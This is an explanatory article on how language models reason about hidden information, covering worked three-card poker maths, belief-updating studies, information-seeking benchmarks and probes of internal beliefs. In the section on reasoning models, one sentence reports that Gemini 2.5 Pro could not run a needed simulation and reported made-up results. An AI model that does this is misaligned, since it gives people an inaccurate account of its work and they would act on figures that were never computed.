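# How language models reason and act on incomplete or misleading information in strategic settings

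## How games with hidden information work

In a strategic setting, the outcome for each party depends on the choices of the others. Examples include auctions, wage negotiations and card games. In most of these settings, at least one party has private information: a card, a cost or an intention that the others cannot see. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic settings, defines what it means to act well in them. A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Researchers now test these programs in card games and mock negotiations to measure how well they reason about hidden information. The interest is partly practical. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) identifies negotiation and policy advice as fields where people already use language models for strategic decisions. Games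 also have an advantage over real negotiations because researchers can often compute the right answer.

### Chance and choice

A person buying a used car relies partly on information the seller has chosen with a buyer in mind. The seller decides which photographs to show, how to word the advertisement and when to mention the new brakes. This differs from a farmer's uncertainty about rain, because the clouds are the same whoever looks at them. If no photograph shows the underside of the car, that may mean rust or nothing, depending on what sellers of sound cars usually do. Their habits can also change, because once buyers treat a missing photograph as a sign of rust, sellers of sound cars have a reason to include one.

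The farmer and the buyer both infer a hidden fact from evidence, and both need to know how likely that evidence would be if the fact were true. The farmer can get this probability from weather records, but the buyer's depends on the policy of another agent, who may have chosen it by considering how buyers react. Card games contain both kinds of uncertainty. The shuffle determines who holds which cards, with odds anyone can calculate, and the players then decide what to reveal to each other.

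### Imperfect and incomplete information

Game theorists distinguish between imperfect and incomplete information. A game has imperfect information if some player must act without having seen every earlier move, including chance moves such as the deal of the cards. It has incomplete information if some player does not fully know the rules, which here include what the other players stand to gain or lose, which actions are open to them, and how much they know. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) makes this distinction. Poker has imperfect but complete information, since everybody knows the deck and the stakes. Harsanyi's example of incomplete information is a pair of competing firms that set prices without knowing each other's costs or financial resources.

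Games with incomplete information looked intractable because reasoning about the other players' beliefs never ends. The price one firm should set depends on what it expects a second firm's costs to be, on what it expects the second firm to believe about the first firm's costs, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this regress by treating the game as if it began with a lottery that assigns each player a type. A type covers everything private about a player, including its payoffs, its resources, and how much it knows about the others. Each player learns only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. The firms are then like card players who have looked at their own hands, and the methods that work for card games apply to them.

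The device assumes that all players start from the same odds. Harsanyi made this assumption for most of his theory and treated separately the case where players' probabilities could not have come from shared starting odds. The assumption is harmless in a card game, where anyone can count the deck, but it is a strong one in a negotiation between strangers.

Research on language models often uses the terms "incomplete information" and "type" more loosely than Harsanyi did. Sobotka and colleagues call information incomplete when a player does not know the opponent's habits of play, and they note that this departs from Harsanyi's usage. In a poker prompt from *EpiAgent* (2026), the model's tasks include inferring the opponent's "types and strategy styles". This stretches the original sense of a type, because a person who bluffs too often need not have unusual payoffs. A player can still reason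 about such a person in Harsanyi's way, by listing the possible kinds of opponent and weighing each against the evidence.

### Beliefs, responses and equilibrium

A belief, in this literature, is a probability distribution over the facts hidden from a player. "One half Jack, one half King" is a belief. Evidence changes it by Bayes' rule: take the probability of each possibility before the evidence, multiply it by the probability that this possibility would have produced the evidence, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. The rescaled distribution is the posterior. With two possibilities, A and B, the rule has a short form:

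odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if A) / P(evidence if B)

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given a player's belief about the other players. Sometimes the same action is best whatever the player believes. In one game that Sobotka and colleagues gave language models, action A earns the player 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on what the opponent does, and action B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is always the best response. They drew the payoffs at random. When a player's four payoffs are independent draws from the same range, half of all games have an action that is best whatever the opponent does. A model can therefore choose correctly in many of these games without forming any view of its opponent.

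A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every position the player might face. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the game just described, the opponent also does better with B in every case, so both playing B is an equilibrium. Other games have no equilibrium in fixed plans. Anyone who plays rock, paper, scissors predictably will lose to an attentive opponent, and in equilibrium each player chooses among the three at random with equal probability. A rule that chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy, and its purpose is to leave the opponent nothing to exploit.

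### Three-card poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough that he could compute every optimal strategy. The deck has three cards, here a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and draws a card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player either checks, which means passing, or bets one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice, and if both check, the higher card takes the pot. A player facing a bet can fold, which gives up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. The game allows thirty courses of play, and Kuhn counted 27 complete plans for the first player and 64 for the second. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* (2026) is one of many works that test language models on this game, because it has an exact solution yet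 still calls for bluffing.

Suppose you hold the Queen and the opponent bets. The opponent has either the Jack, which you beat, or the King, which beats you, and before the bet the two were equally likely. The pot holds three chips, two antes and the bet, and calling costs you one. If p is the probability that the opponent has the Jack, calling gains on average, compared with folding,

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 chips.

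So you should call if p is above 1/4 and fold if it is below. At exactly 1/4 it makes no difference.

Counting the deck will not give you p. That depends on how the opponent bets. Let j be the probability that this opponent bets when holding the Jack, and k the probability of a bet with the King. Since the two cards were equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

p = j / (j + k).

An opponent who bets the King three times as often as the Jack brings p to 1/4 and leaves you indifferent. Other opponents do not:

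| How often the opponent bets the Jack | Probability of a Jack after a bet | Average gain from calling | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | −1 | Fold |
| One sixth as often as the King | 1/7 | −3/7 | Fold |
| One third as often as the King | 1/4 | 0 | Either |
| Half as often as the King | 1/3 | +1/3 | Call |
| As often as the King | 1/2 | +1 | Call |

You observe the same single bet in every row, but what you can infer from it depends on your model of the player who made it.

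The middle row is Kuhn's equilibrium. After a check, the second player should always bet the King and should bet the Jack one time in three. The first player may bet the King at any frequency, but must then bet the Jack one third as often. Any other ratio would make either calling or folding clearly better for a player holding the Queen. If your opponent bluffed less, you would fold every Queen, so bluffs against a Queen would always succeed and your opponent would want to bluff more. If your opponent bluffed more, you would call with every Queen, and the bluffs would lose money.

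The same reasoning from the other chair settles how often a Queen should call. Take a first player who holds the Jack. Checking loses the ante for certain, because the Jack cannot win a comparison of cards. A bet meets the King half the time, and the King always calls, so the bluffer loses one chip more than by checking. The other half of the time it meets the Queen. If the Queen calls, which happens with probability c, the bluffer again loses one extra chip, and if the Queen folds, the bluffer ends two chips better off than by checking. The average gain from bluffing is therefore

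½ × (−1) + ½ × [−c + 2(1 − c)] = ½ × (1 − 3c).

A bluff is profitable if a player holding the Queen calls less than one time in three, which is how often the second player calls with a Queen in Kuhn's solution. A first player who has checked a Queen and then faces a bet should call at a rate of one third plus the rate at which he bets a Jack. When both players play this way, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn attributed to having to take the initiative.

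Whether bluffing is worthwhile depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes, and once the bet reaches twice the ante, the first player never bluffs and the second bets only with the King. By the same calculation as above, a bluffer would risk two antes to win two. The opponent has the King half the time, so even if the opponent always folded the Queen, the bluff would only break even.

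An equilibrium strategy protects a player in a game like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it does not take full advantage of a weak opponent. Against somebody who never bluffs, calling with a Queen loses one more chip than folding. The difference between equilibrium play and an opponent's actual play also affects what researchers count as a correct belief. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, score language models' beliefs against the posterior that would be right if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy. One of their four opponents always bets. A model that noticed this and put the chance of a Jack at 1/2 would be right but would lose marks, because the benchmark is 1/4. They acknowledge this problem. Sobotka and colleagues instead based the likelihoods on the actual opponents, which were also language models, in a larger version of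 the game with three players and twenty cards. For each card an opponent might hold, they computed how likely the opponent would have been to take the action it took. These probabilities are closer to what a player needs to know, although no player could look them up during the game.

### Four ways to mislead

A bet with the Jack can mislead an opponent without asserting anything. People also mislead with words and with silence, and the terms for this have borderline cases. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. A misleading truth is a true statement the speaker chooses because the hearer will infer something false from it. Withholding is keeping silent about something the other party would want to know. A bluff is a move that signals strength the player does not have, in a setting where everyone understands that such moves are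 part of the game.

Suppose a man would sell his car for 900 and has no other buyer. He lies if he says that he has an offer of 1,200. He tells a misleading truth if he says that several people have written to him about the car, when in fact all of them wrote to decline it. He withholds information if he does not mention the rust, and he bluffs if he gets up to leave when the buyer offers 1,000. In each case the buyer has the same problem as in the example of the Queen. He must judge how likely each kind of seller he might be facing would be to make that remark, stay silent or make that gesture.

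### How a language model plays

Language models read and write text, so researchers have to describe the game in writing. *MEMO* (2026) includes a prompt, the text that the model receives, for the exact position worked out above. The prompt gives the rules of three-card poker, followed by the model's card (a Queen), the other player's bet, and the two available moves, fold and call. A program finds the move in the model's reply and passes it to the game. On its next turn, the model receives a new prompt with the updated history. In games with conversation, the model's output may be a message, such as a one-word clue in The Chameleon, a party game in which all players but one share a secret word.

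In the *MEMO* prompt, the match lasts three rounds and the player with the most chips at the end wins, which changes when a player should call. *EpiAgent* has the same rule with five rounds. If the players are tied before the last round, folding a Queen loses the match, but calling wins it if the opponent has the Jack. Calling is then right for any p above zero, so a researcher who applied the threshold of 1/4 to that hand would mark some bad folds as correct.

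Kingston and colleagues use "agent" to mean the model together with its prompts, the program that extracts its move and the settings under which it runs. A change in any of these can change the play, so their results describe the whole agent rather than the model alone. They tested three small open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. One of them, OLMo-2-13B-Instruct, ignored its card throughout three-card poker, making the same move whenever it had the same options. In an earlier round of tests, with a different version of the prompt, it had done so in at most 37% of its decisions, depending on the opponent. Another of the three, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, changed in the opposite direction.

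A model's temperature setting can prevent it from playing a mixed strategy. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At temperature zero, which both Kingston and colleagues and Sobotka and colleagues used for their main experiments, the model always gives its most probable reply. It therefore makes the same move whenever it sees the same text, and it cannot bluff one time in three unless something in the text varies. To avoid this problem, researchers can measure the probability that the model assigns to each legal move and treat those probabilities as its mixed strategy. They can also raise the temperature. At 0.2, OLMo's constant play in three-card poker disappeared, although random variation alone could have that effect.

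A model in these experiments also has no memory of earlier hands except what the text contains. Kingston and colleagues compared agents with no record of past hands, agents with a one-line running summary, and agents with both the summary and a transcript of recent hands. Without a record, a model facing an opponent who never bluffs cannot tell which row of the table it is in.

Designs also differ in whether the model may write out its reasoning before it moves. Sobotka and colleagues asked for a single line containing only the action, which leaves no room for reasoning in the visible answer. Reasoning models routinely write out intermediate steps before they answer, because developers train them to. *EpiAgent* divides the task within the prompt into separate abilities: inferring what kind of opponent the model faces, predicting the opponent's next move, and planning the model's own action.

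Researchers can ask a model how likely each possible hidden card is, and the probabilities it gives are its stated belief. Kingston and colleagues asked this separately, after the model had moved, and didn't show it the move it had made. Their question assumed an opponent who couldn't be exploited, but their request for a move didn't describe the opponent. A model might therefore assume a different opponent when choosing its move, and so use a different row of the table. They name this as the main alternative explanation for mismatches between a model's stated beliefs and its moves.

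### Where play can go wrong

A model can go wrong at several steps between reading a description of a position and choosing a move. When it holds the Queen, it may miss evidence, such as the opponent having bet two hands ago and then turned over a Jack. It may notice the evidence but form a poor belief from it, for instance by still putting the probability that the opponent holds the Jack at 1/2 after a bet from someone who seldom bluffs. When it holds the Jack, it may badly predict whether an opponent with the Queen would call. It may also state a sound belief and then choose an action that the belief does not support, such as folding the Queen after putting the probability of a Jack at 1/2. If the players can talk, it may give away its card in a message.

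Sobotka and colleagues treat two of these breaks separately, one between observations and beliefs and one between beliefs and actions. Kingston and colleagues add that the two can fail independently, since a player can act against a correct belief or faithfully follow a wrong one. Counting the chips won or lost doesn't distinguish these cases. Against an opponent who bets every Jack and every King, a model that folds its Queen to each bet loses one chip each time, whether it wrongly believes the opponent never bluffs or knows the correct odds but miscalculates what to do. A model can also play its Queens perfectly against this opponent by calling every bet without considering its own card.

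## Gathering evidence and revising beliefs

A player who misjudges the odds that an opponent holds a particular card may have misread the opponent, or may be poor at weighing evidence in general. To distinguish these causes, researchers test how beliefs change when nobody has chosen the evidence to mislead. Psychologists ran such tests on people decades before anyone ran them on language models.

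### How people revise beliefs

In the bookbag-and-poker-chips task, which dates from the 1960s, one bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random, then draws chips from it one at a time, replacing each one. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. If twelve draws give eight red chips and four blue, four of the reds cancel the blues, and the other four leave odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. The psychologist Ward Edwards reported that people typically answer between 0.7 and 0.8. Psychologists call this conservatism, which *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) defines as adjusting beliefs less than Bayes' rule predicts. One explanation is that people estimate likelihoods from a few noisy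 mental samples, which weakens the update.

Base-rate neglect looks like the opposite mistake. *CogBias* (2026) describes it as ignoring prior probabilities when given diagnostic information. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test comes out positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive, while 99 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. Only 8 of the 107 people who test positive have the disease, or about 7%, but people often give a far higher figure. Research cited in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that they do better when the problem uses counts of people rather than percentages.

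Both errors can occur in the same person. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum: the log-odds before the evidence plus the log of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. A model associated with the economist David Grether gives each term a weight:

log-odds afterwards = a × log-odds beforehand + b × log of the likelihood ratio

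Bayes' rule sets both weights, a and b, to 1. A conservative person has b below 1, and a person who neglects base rates has a below 1. With a = 0 and b = 0.4, a person would answer 0.80 in the chip task, which is too low, and 0.70 in the disease problem, which is ten times the correct answer. The chip task cannot reveal base-rate neglect because the two bags start out equally likely, so the first term is zero whatever the value of a.

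People also differ from each other. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed four experiments in which people judged which of two bingo cages a sample of balls came from. Some subjects leaned too heavily on the sample and others on the prior odds. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people revise their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. The change from one to the other happens at evidence that should move a belief from 0.5 to 0.64. A single red chip from the 70/30 bags is stronger evidence than that, so the finding predicts conservatism in the chip task. By the fitted curve, people reach a belief of only about 0.88 when the evidence justifies 0.95.

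These errors often have little effect on people's choices. Mu and colleagues found that people's chance of picking the right cage was more than 96% of that of a perfect user of Bayes' rule. Someone who answers 0.8 instead of 0.97 still picks the more likely bag. An error in a belief changes a choice only if it moves the belief across a threshold, such as the 1/4 at which a poker player with the Queen should start to call.

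### Updates too small and too large

A model's updates can be consistent with its own view of the evidence even if that view is wrong. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) introduces a measure of this consistency. In one example, a speaker is discussing literature, and the researchers measure the probabilities the model assigns to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker expresses a preference for social observers. They also measure how probable the model finds that preference when the speaker has already named Austen, and when the speaker has named Shakespeare. The ratio of these last two probabilities is the model's own likelihood ratio, which determines how far its odds should have moved.

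The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the changes in log-odds that a model makes and those that Bayes' rule prescribes, measured over many such cases. Imran and colleagues computed it from 6,460 cases for models from five open families, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and it correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906).

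A correlation, however, ignores the size of the updates, so a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. Every model moved too little. For the largest Qwen model, the slope of actual changes against prescribed changes was 0.48, so evidence that should have quadrupled the odds on Austen would on average have roughly doubled them. About a quarter of that model's updates went in the wrong direction. The researchers could not fully explain the small updates, but suspected they arose because the sentences used as evidence were much less probable, as text, than the authors' names. They tested only models that had learned to predict text, without the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

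Models with that later training can err the other way. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted the chip task for seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest version the model sees up to 100 flips of a biased coin, and after each one it gives the probability of heads on the next. Starting with no opinion about the bias, Bayes' rule prescribes

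(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips),

which is 0.75 after eight heads in ten flips. All the models tended to move in the right direction. Small ones often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones frequently went too far, toward 0 or 1.

A second task tests separately whether a model can infer a hidden fact and whether it can use it. The model reads descriptions of four types of film viewer, then sees 50 ratings by one viewer and has to identify the viewer's type and predict how they will rate another film. Neutral labels replace the film titles so that knowledge of cinema cannot help. The score for each answer is its total variation distance from the answer given by Bayes' rule, which is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

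| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The larger models inferred the type better, yet their predicted distributions of ratings were further from the correct ones. Some distance was unavoidable, because the models saw only each type's average ratings while the benchmark used the full distributions. But every model had this same limitation, so it cannot explain why the larger models' predictions were further off. Overconfidence could explain it, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on a single rating will be far from a correct distribution spread over several.

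In the third task, medical triage, a simulated patient describes symptoms accurately, exaggerates them, plays them down or insists on a self-diagnosis, and the model must judge how urgent the case is. The strongest models came to assign a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true style. Their judgments of urgency hardly improved as the conversation went on, but several mid-sized and large models did better once the prompt stated the style they had already inferred, so they had failed to apply information they had. Even with accurate patients, the seven models misclassified between 54% and 95% of urgent cases as emergencies.

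### Models that reason before answering

None of the models in these two studies wrote out its reasoning before answering, and doing so makes a large difference. Mu and colleagues saw an early sign of this when they gave the problems from the cage experiments to several versions of ChatGPT, which explained their answers. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior odds, and its efficiency was 12% below people's in one experiment and 22% below in another. GPT-4 usually knew that Bayes' rule applied but made algebra mistakes, GPT-4o did slightly better than people, and the reasoning model o1 was nearly perfect in a limited test.

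Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, ran a harder test on open models released up to 2026. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the starting odds, the probabilities of various hidden attributes for each class, and the probabilities of each experiment's results given those attributes. The model had to use these to work out how probable a result was for each class. It chose experiments and revised its beliefs after each result. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a program that followed Bayes' rule did. Three of the models could also reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, they gave almost exactly the right posterior probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B matched the program's success in finding the true class. The remaining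 errors were arithmetic mistakes.

In a version whose probabilities have no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but could not run one, so it reported made-up results. When it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the program.

The same study found that consistency depends on whether a model makes related forecasts in one conversation or several. The researchers looked for contradictions in forecasts of real events, such as giving an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5. Someone with those beliefs would pay 1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out 1, and so would lose money whatever happens. In separate conversations, almost every model tested contradicted itself in more than half of the cases, but within a single conversation Gemma-4-31B did so in only one case in 30. Kingston and colleagues asked for a model's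 poker move and its belief separately, which could explain some of the mismatches they observed.

Outside exercises that supply the probabilities, a model has to estimate them itself. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a benchmark on which six frontier models gave starting estimates that were often inaccurate and overconfident, and more reasoning effort barely helped. Strong models also mishandle the order of evidence. The order in which independent pieces of evidence arrive should not matter, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one factor for each piece. But in mock criminal cases described in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the models' probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to follow Bayes' rule did not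 remove the effect.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, on choosing laboratory experiments from seven published datasets. They had no exact posterior to compare the models' beliefs with, so they checked whether the models' current estimates predicted the direction of their next revisions. A rational agent's estimates should not, because an agent that expects new evidence to raise its estimate should raise it now. The models' high estimates tended to fall and their low ones to rise, which suggests that they had overreacted to each batch of data. This happened on every dataset, even when the prompt hid the chemistry. Measurement noise can make a rational agent appear to overreact, but the researchers had corrected for it.

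In contrast, *DERELAB* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, tended to keep an earlier conclusion after new information overturned it. The test gives models rules that allow exceptions, asks for a conclusion, and then adds the new information. Several models correctly identified this information as weakening the conclusion but still affirmed the conclusion in the same turn. The bias was much smaller in simpler problems, where members of a class inherit its properties, and almost vanished there for GPT-5-mini. These results are compatible with those of Akke and colleagues, who measured graded estimates under a stream of noisy numbers, whereas *DERELAB* asks for a yes or no after the model has already committed to an answer in the conversation.

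### What a piece of information is worth

So far, players have mostly received evidence without looking for it. Usually they can also look for more, but this takes time or other resources, so they have to decide whether it is worthwhile. The value of information is the expected payoff of deciding after seeing it, minus the expected payoff of deciding now.

Suppose you hold the Queen in three-card poker, your opponent has bet, and someone offers to sell you a look at the opponent's card. Let p again be the probability that it is the Jack. Without the look you would fold, which gains nothing, or call, which gains 4p − 1 chips on average compared with folding, whichever is better. With the look you would call only against the Jack and gain 3 chips each time, or 3p on average. The look is therefore worth

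3p − max(0, 4p − 1) chips.

This is zero when p is 0 or 1, because you would learn nothing. It is half a chip when p is 1/2 and peaks at three quarters of a chip when p is 1/4, where calling and folding would otherwise be equally good.

Many experiments instead measure information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty regardless of any decision. It is measured in bits. A yes-or-no question yields one bit if both answers are equally likely. Two pieces of information can yield the same number of bits but differ in value. Against an opponent who bets every card, looking at their card yields one bit whether you hold the Queen or the King. The look is worth half a chip if you hold the Queen but nothing if you hold the King, because with the King you will call and win anyway. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, make the same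 point about a recruiter, who may gain one bit from asking either whether a candidate would relocate or whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea. They also asked 11 open models which statements were worth pursuing for a given purpose. The models disagreed widely, with most correlations between pairs of models falling between 0.2 and 0.6, so the choice of model affects what an agent will try to find out.

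People tend to stop gathering information too soon. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), people assessing candidates acquired an average of 2.3 pieces of information about each. Under Bayes' rule, they should have acquired at least three every time, but they acquired fewer in 54% of cases, even though more information was cheap. People also choose the wrong kind of information. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, subjects bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones, as one would expect from people who overrate weak evidence.

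### Asking good questions

Guessing games show whether a model asks useful questions. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) tested small open models on identifying one of the world's 40 largest cities with up to 30 yes-or-no questions. Forty equally likely cities amount to 5.3 bits of uncertainty, so a player who halves the list each time needs about six questions. When the models could see the remaining candidates, most found the city every time, and the best, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning, took 7.1 turns on average.

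The results changed when the researchers hid the list. Qwen3-8B then won 94% of games with reasoning and 8% without. Even without reasoning, its questions yielded 4.95 of the 5.3 bits on average, so they do not explain the drop. The answers had typically narrowed the field to one or two cities, but the model usually failed to name the right one. Reasoning seems to have helped it keep track of what it had already learned. Not all models need to reason to do well, since Llama-3.1-8B, which does not reason before answering, won 81% of games under the same conditions.

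In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) also studied how players decide when to stop asking questions. In their cooperative version of Battleship, a captain tries to sink hidden ships with at most 40 shots and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. They compared 42 people with GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout as captain. People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions a game, several of them early and some later. Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o asked 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all of its questions at the start. About 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could not have provided any new information. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions.

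The researchers then helped the weaker models with a program that kept a sample of the boards still consistent with the answers. When the program only picked the most informative of several questions the model proposed, the models' questions improved but their shooting hardly did. The large gains came when it also used the answers to choose shots and to decide when to ask. It decides when to ask using a version of the value of information. If the best shot now has a 30% chance of hitting, and the best shot after a question would have a 40% chance on average, the program discounts the 40% by 5% to get 38%, and asks because that is still above 30%. With all three kinds of help, Llama-4-Scout went from beating people in 8% of matched games to 82%, and beat an unaided GPT-5 in 67%. GPT-5 gained little from help with questions and shots. The method needs a program that can generate possible boards,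 which is easy to write for Battleship. Writing one that generates the possible situations in a negotiation would be much harder.

Answering an agent's questions takes a person's time and patience. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh this burden against the expected benefit of an answer, in tasks that included medical diagnosis and flight booking. Their method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask.

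### Testing before acting

When nobody can answer a player's question, the player can learn only by trying something. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.0 steer a simulated robot arm whose controls were off by a constant amount. A few test movements would have revealed the error. With four existing planning methods, Gemini succeeded in at most 6% of trials, though two of those methods had solved nearly every trial when the controls worked. When prompted to run tests before planning, Gemini succeeded in 80% of trials. GPT-4o's success rate rose only from at most 12% to 22%. Gemini could evidently identify the problem from the right evidence, but did not look for that evidence until told to.

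Trying things out is harder when each trial uses up a chance to earn something. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegates 50 tasks in a row to one of two other agents, one of which is better. A standard statistical rule samples both and then settles mostly on the better one. The language-model agents instead committed to one within the first few tasks and stayed with it, even though it was often the worse one. Similarly, a poker player who decides after two hands that an opponent never bluffs, and folds every Queen from then on, will not see the cards that could prove this wrong.

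The frontier models that chose laboratory experiments had a similar weakness. Akke and colleagues found that the models kept proposing experiments close to those already listed in the prompt, even though they mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. A stronger stated intention to explore did not lead to more unusual choices. Giving the models a statistical tool that reported the uncertainty of each option helped somewhat. Removing the list of past experiments restored exploration, but a card player cannot so easily discard the record of past hands, because it is also the main evidence about the opponent.

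## What models represent, what they state and what they do

Most of the experiments described so far took a model's belief to be the probability it gave when asked. Researchers can also estimate a hidden fact from the model's internal activity, or work out which beliefs would justify its moves. These three measures often disagree. Suppose a model holding the Queen in three-card poker faces a bet. Its stated probability that the opponent holds the Jack is 1/2, but the probability decoded from its internal activity is 1/4, and it folds. Folding makes sense only if the probability is 1/4 or less, so the move fits the decoded belief but not the stated one.

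A move gives less information about a model's beliefs than a stated probability does. The fold implies only that the probability is at most 1/4, and only if the model wants chips and can do the calculation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that gives an event a 60% probability but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. At 60%, the model would gain an average of 0.8 for every 1 it staked, and refusing makes sense only if the probability is below one third. The paper's results suggest that less capable models sometimes report a single underlying estimate on different scales, so the "60%" and the refusal may come from the same estimate.

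### Probes and steering

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or part of a word, and later layers compute from these lists. In gpt-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each list has 2,880 numbers. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a hidden fact from such a list. To build one, researchers record the lists from many games in which they know the fact, and fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum predicts the fact. They then test the probe on games they didn't use for fitting.

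Take an invented model whose list has only two numbers, x and y, and suppose the fitting gives

log-odds of a Jack = 2x − y.

If x is 0.3 and y is 1.7, the log-odds are −1.1, so the odds are about 1 to 3 and the decoded probability is about 1/4.

Steering uses the same weights to change the activity. Adding 0.44 to x and subtracting 0.22 from y brings the log-odds to zero and the decoded probability to 1/2. If the model's choice depends on this estimate, a model holding the Queen should now call. If it still folds, the estimate may have little influence on the move, or the model may rely on a third number that rose and fell with x and y in the recorded games but that the researchers didn't change when they steered.

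To calculate the total variation distance between two beliefs, take the difference between their probabilities for each possibility, ignoring its sign, then add up the differences and halve the total. If a model states 1/2 for the Jack and 1/2 for the King when the posterior is 1/4 and 3/4, the distance is

½ × (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/4.

### Decoded and stated beliefs in three games

Sobotka and colleagues measured all three kinds of belief in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three-player Kuhn poker, The Chameleon with four players, and repeated matrix games, in which each player has two actions and a table gives the payoffs. The probes used the model's activity at the last point before it chose its move. To get the stated belief, the researchers added a question to the same text.

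The researchers looked for five hidden facts: the opponent's mix of actions in a matrix game, the equilibrium of such a game, an opponent's card in poker, the identity of the chameleon, and the secret word that the chameleon has to guess. Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for all but the secret word. The stated beliefs were sometimes only slightly more accurate than always giving the most common answer. The researchers could not fit a probe for the secret word in the usual way, so they used a cruder method, comparing the model's activity with its own representations of the candidate words.

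The comparison favours the probes, which are trained on hundreds or thousands of finished games to relate activity to the right answer, while the model answers without such training. If a model's stated probabilities were always too high by the same amount, they would score badly, but a probe would learn to correct the error. The results show that the activity contains information that the model does not put accurately into words.

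A probe might also do part of the inference itself. Estimating an opponent's mix of actions mostly requires counting past moves, which a weighted sum can do. To check this, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula to the raw history and payoffs instead of Llama's activity. It estimated the opponent's mix almost as well as the probe did, but it did no better than chance on the equilibrium, while the probe did clearly better. The equilibrium is not a weighted sum of the payoffs, so Llama must have done part of the computation.

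The decoded beliefs were less accurate when the models had to chain inferences together. In the simplest condition, the prompt described two types of opponent, for example one who plays A 28% of the time and one who plays it 63%, and the model had to match the history of play to one of them. In the larger models, the decoded belief was correct more than 75% of the time. When each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy dropped below 65%. In the hardest condition, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model first had to work out how each would play in equilibrium. Accuracy stayed low or fell further, sometimes almost to chance. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so information stored in a form too complicated for the simple probes does not fully explain it.

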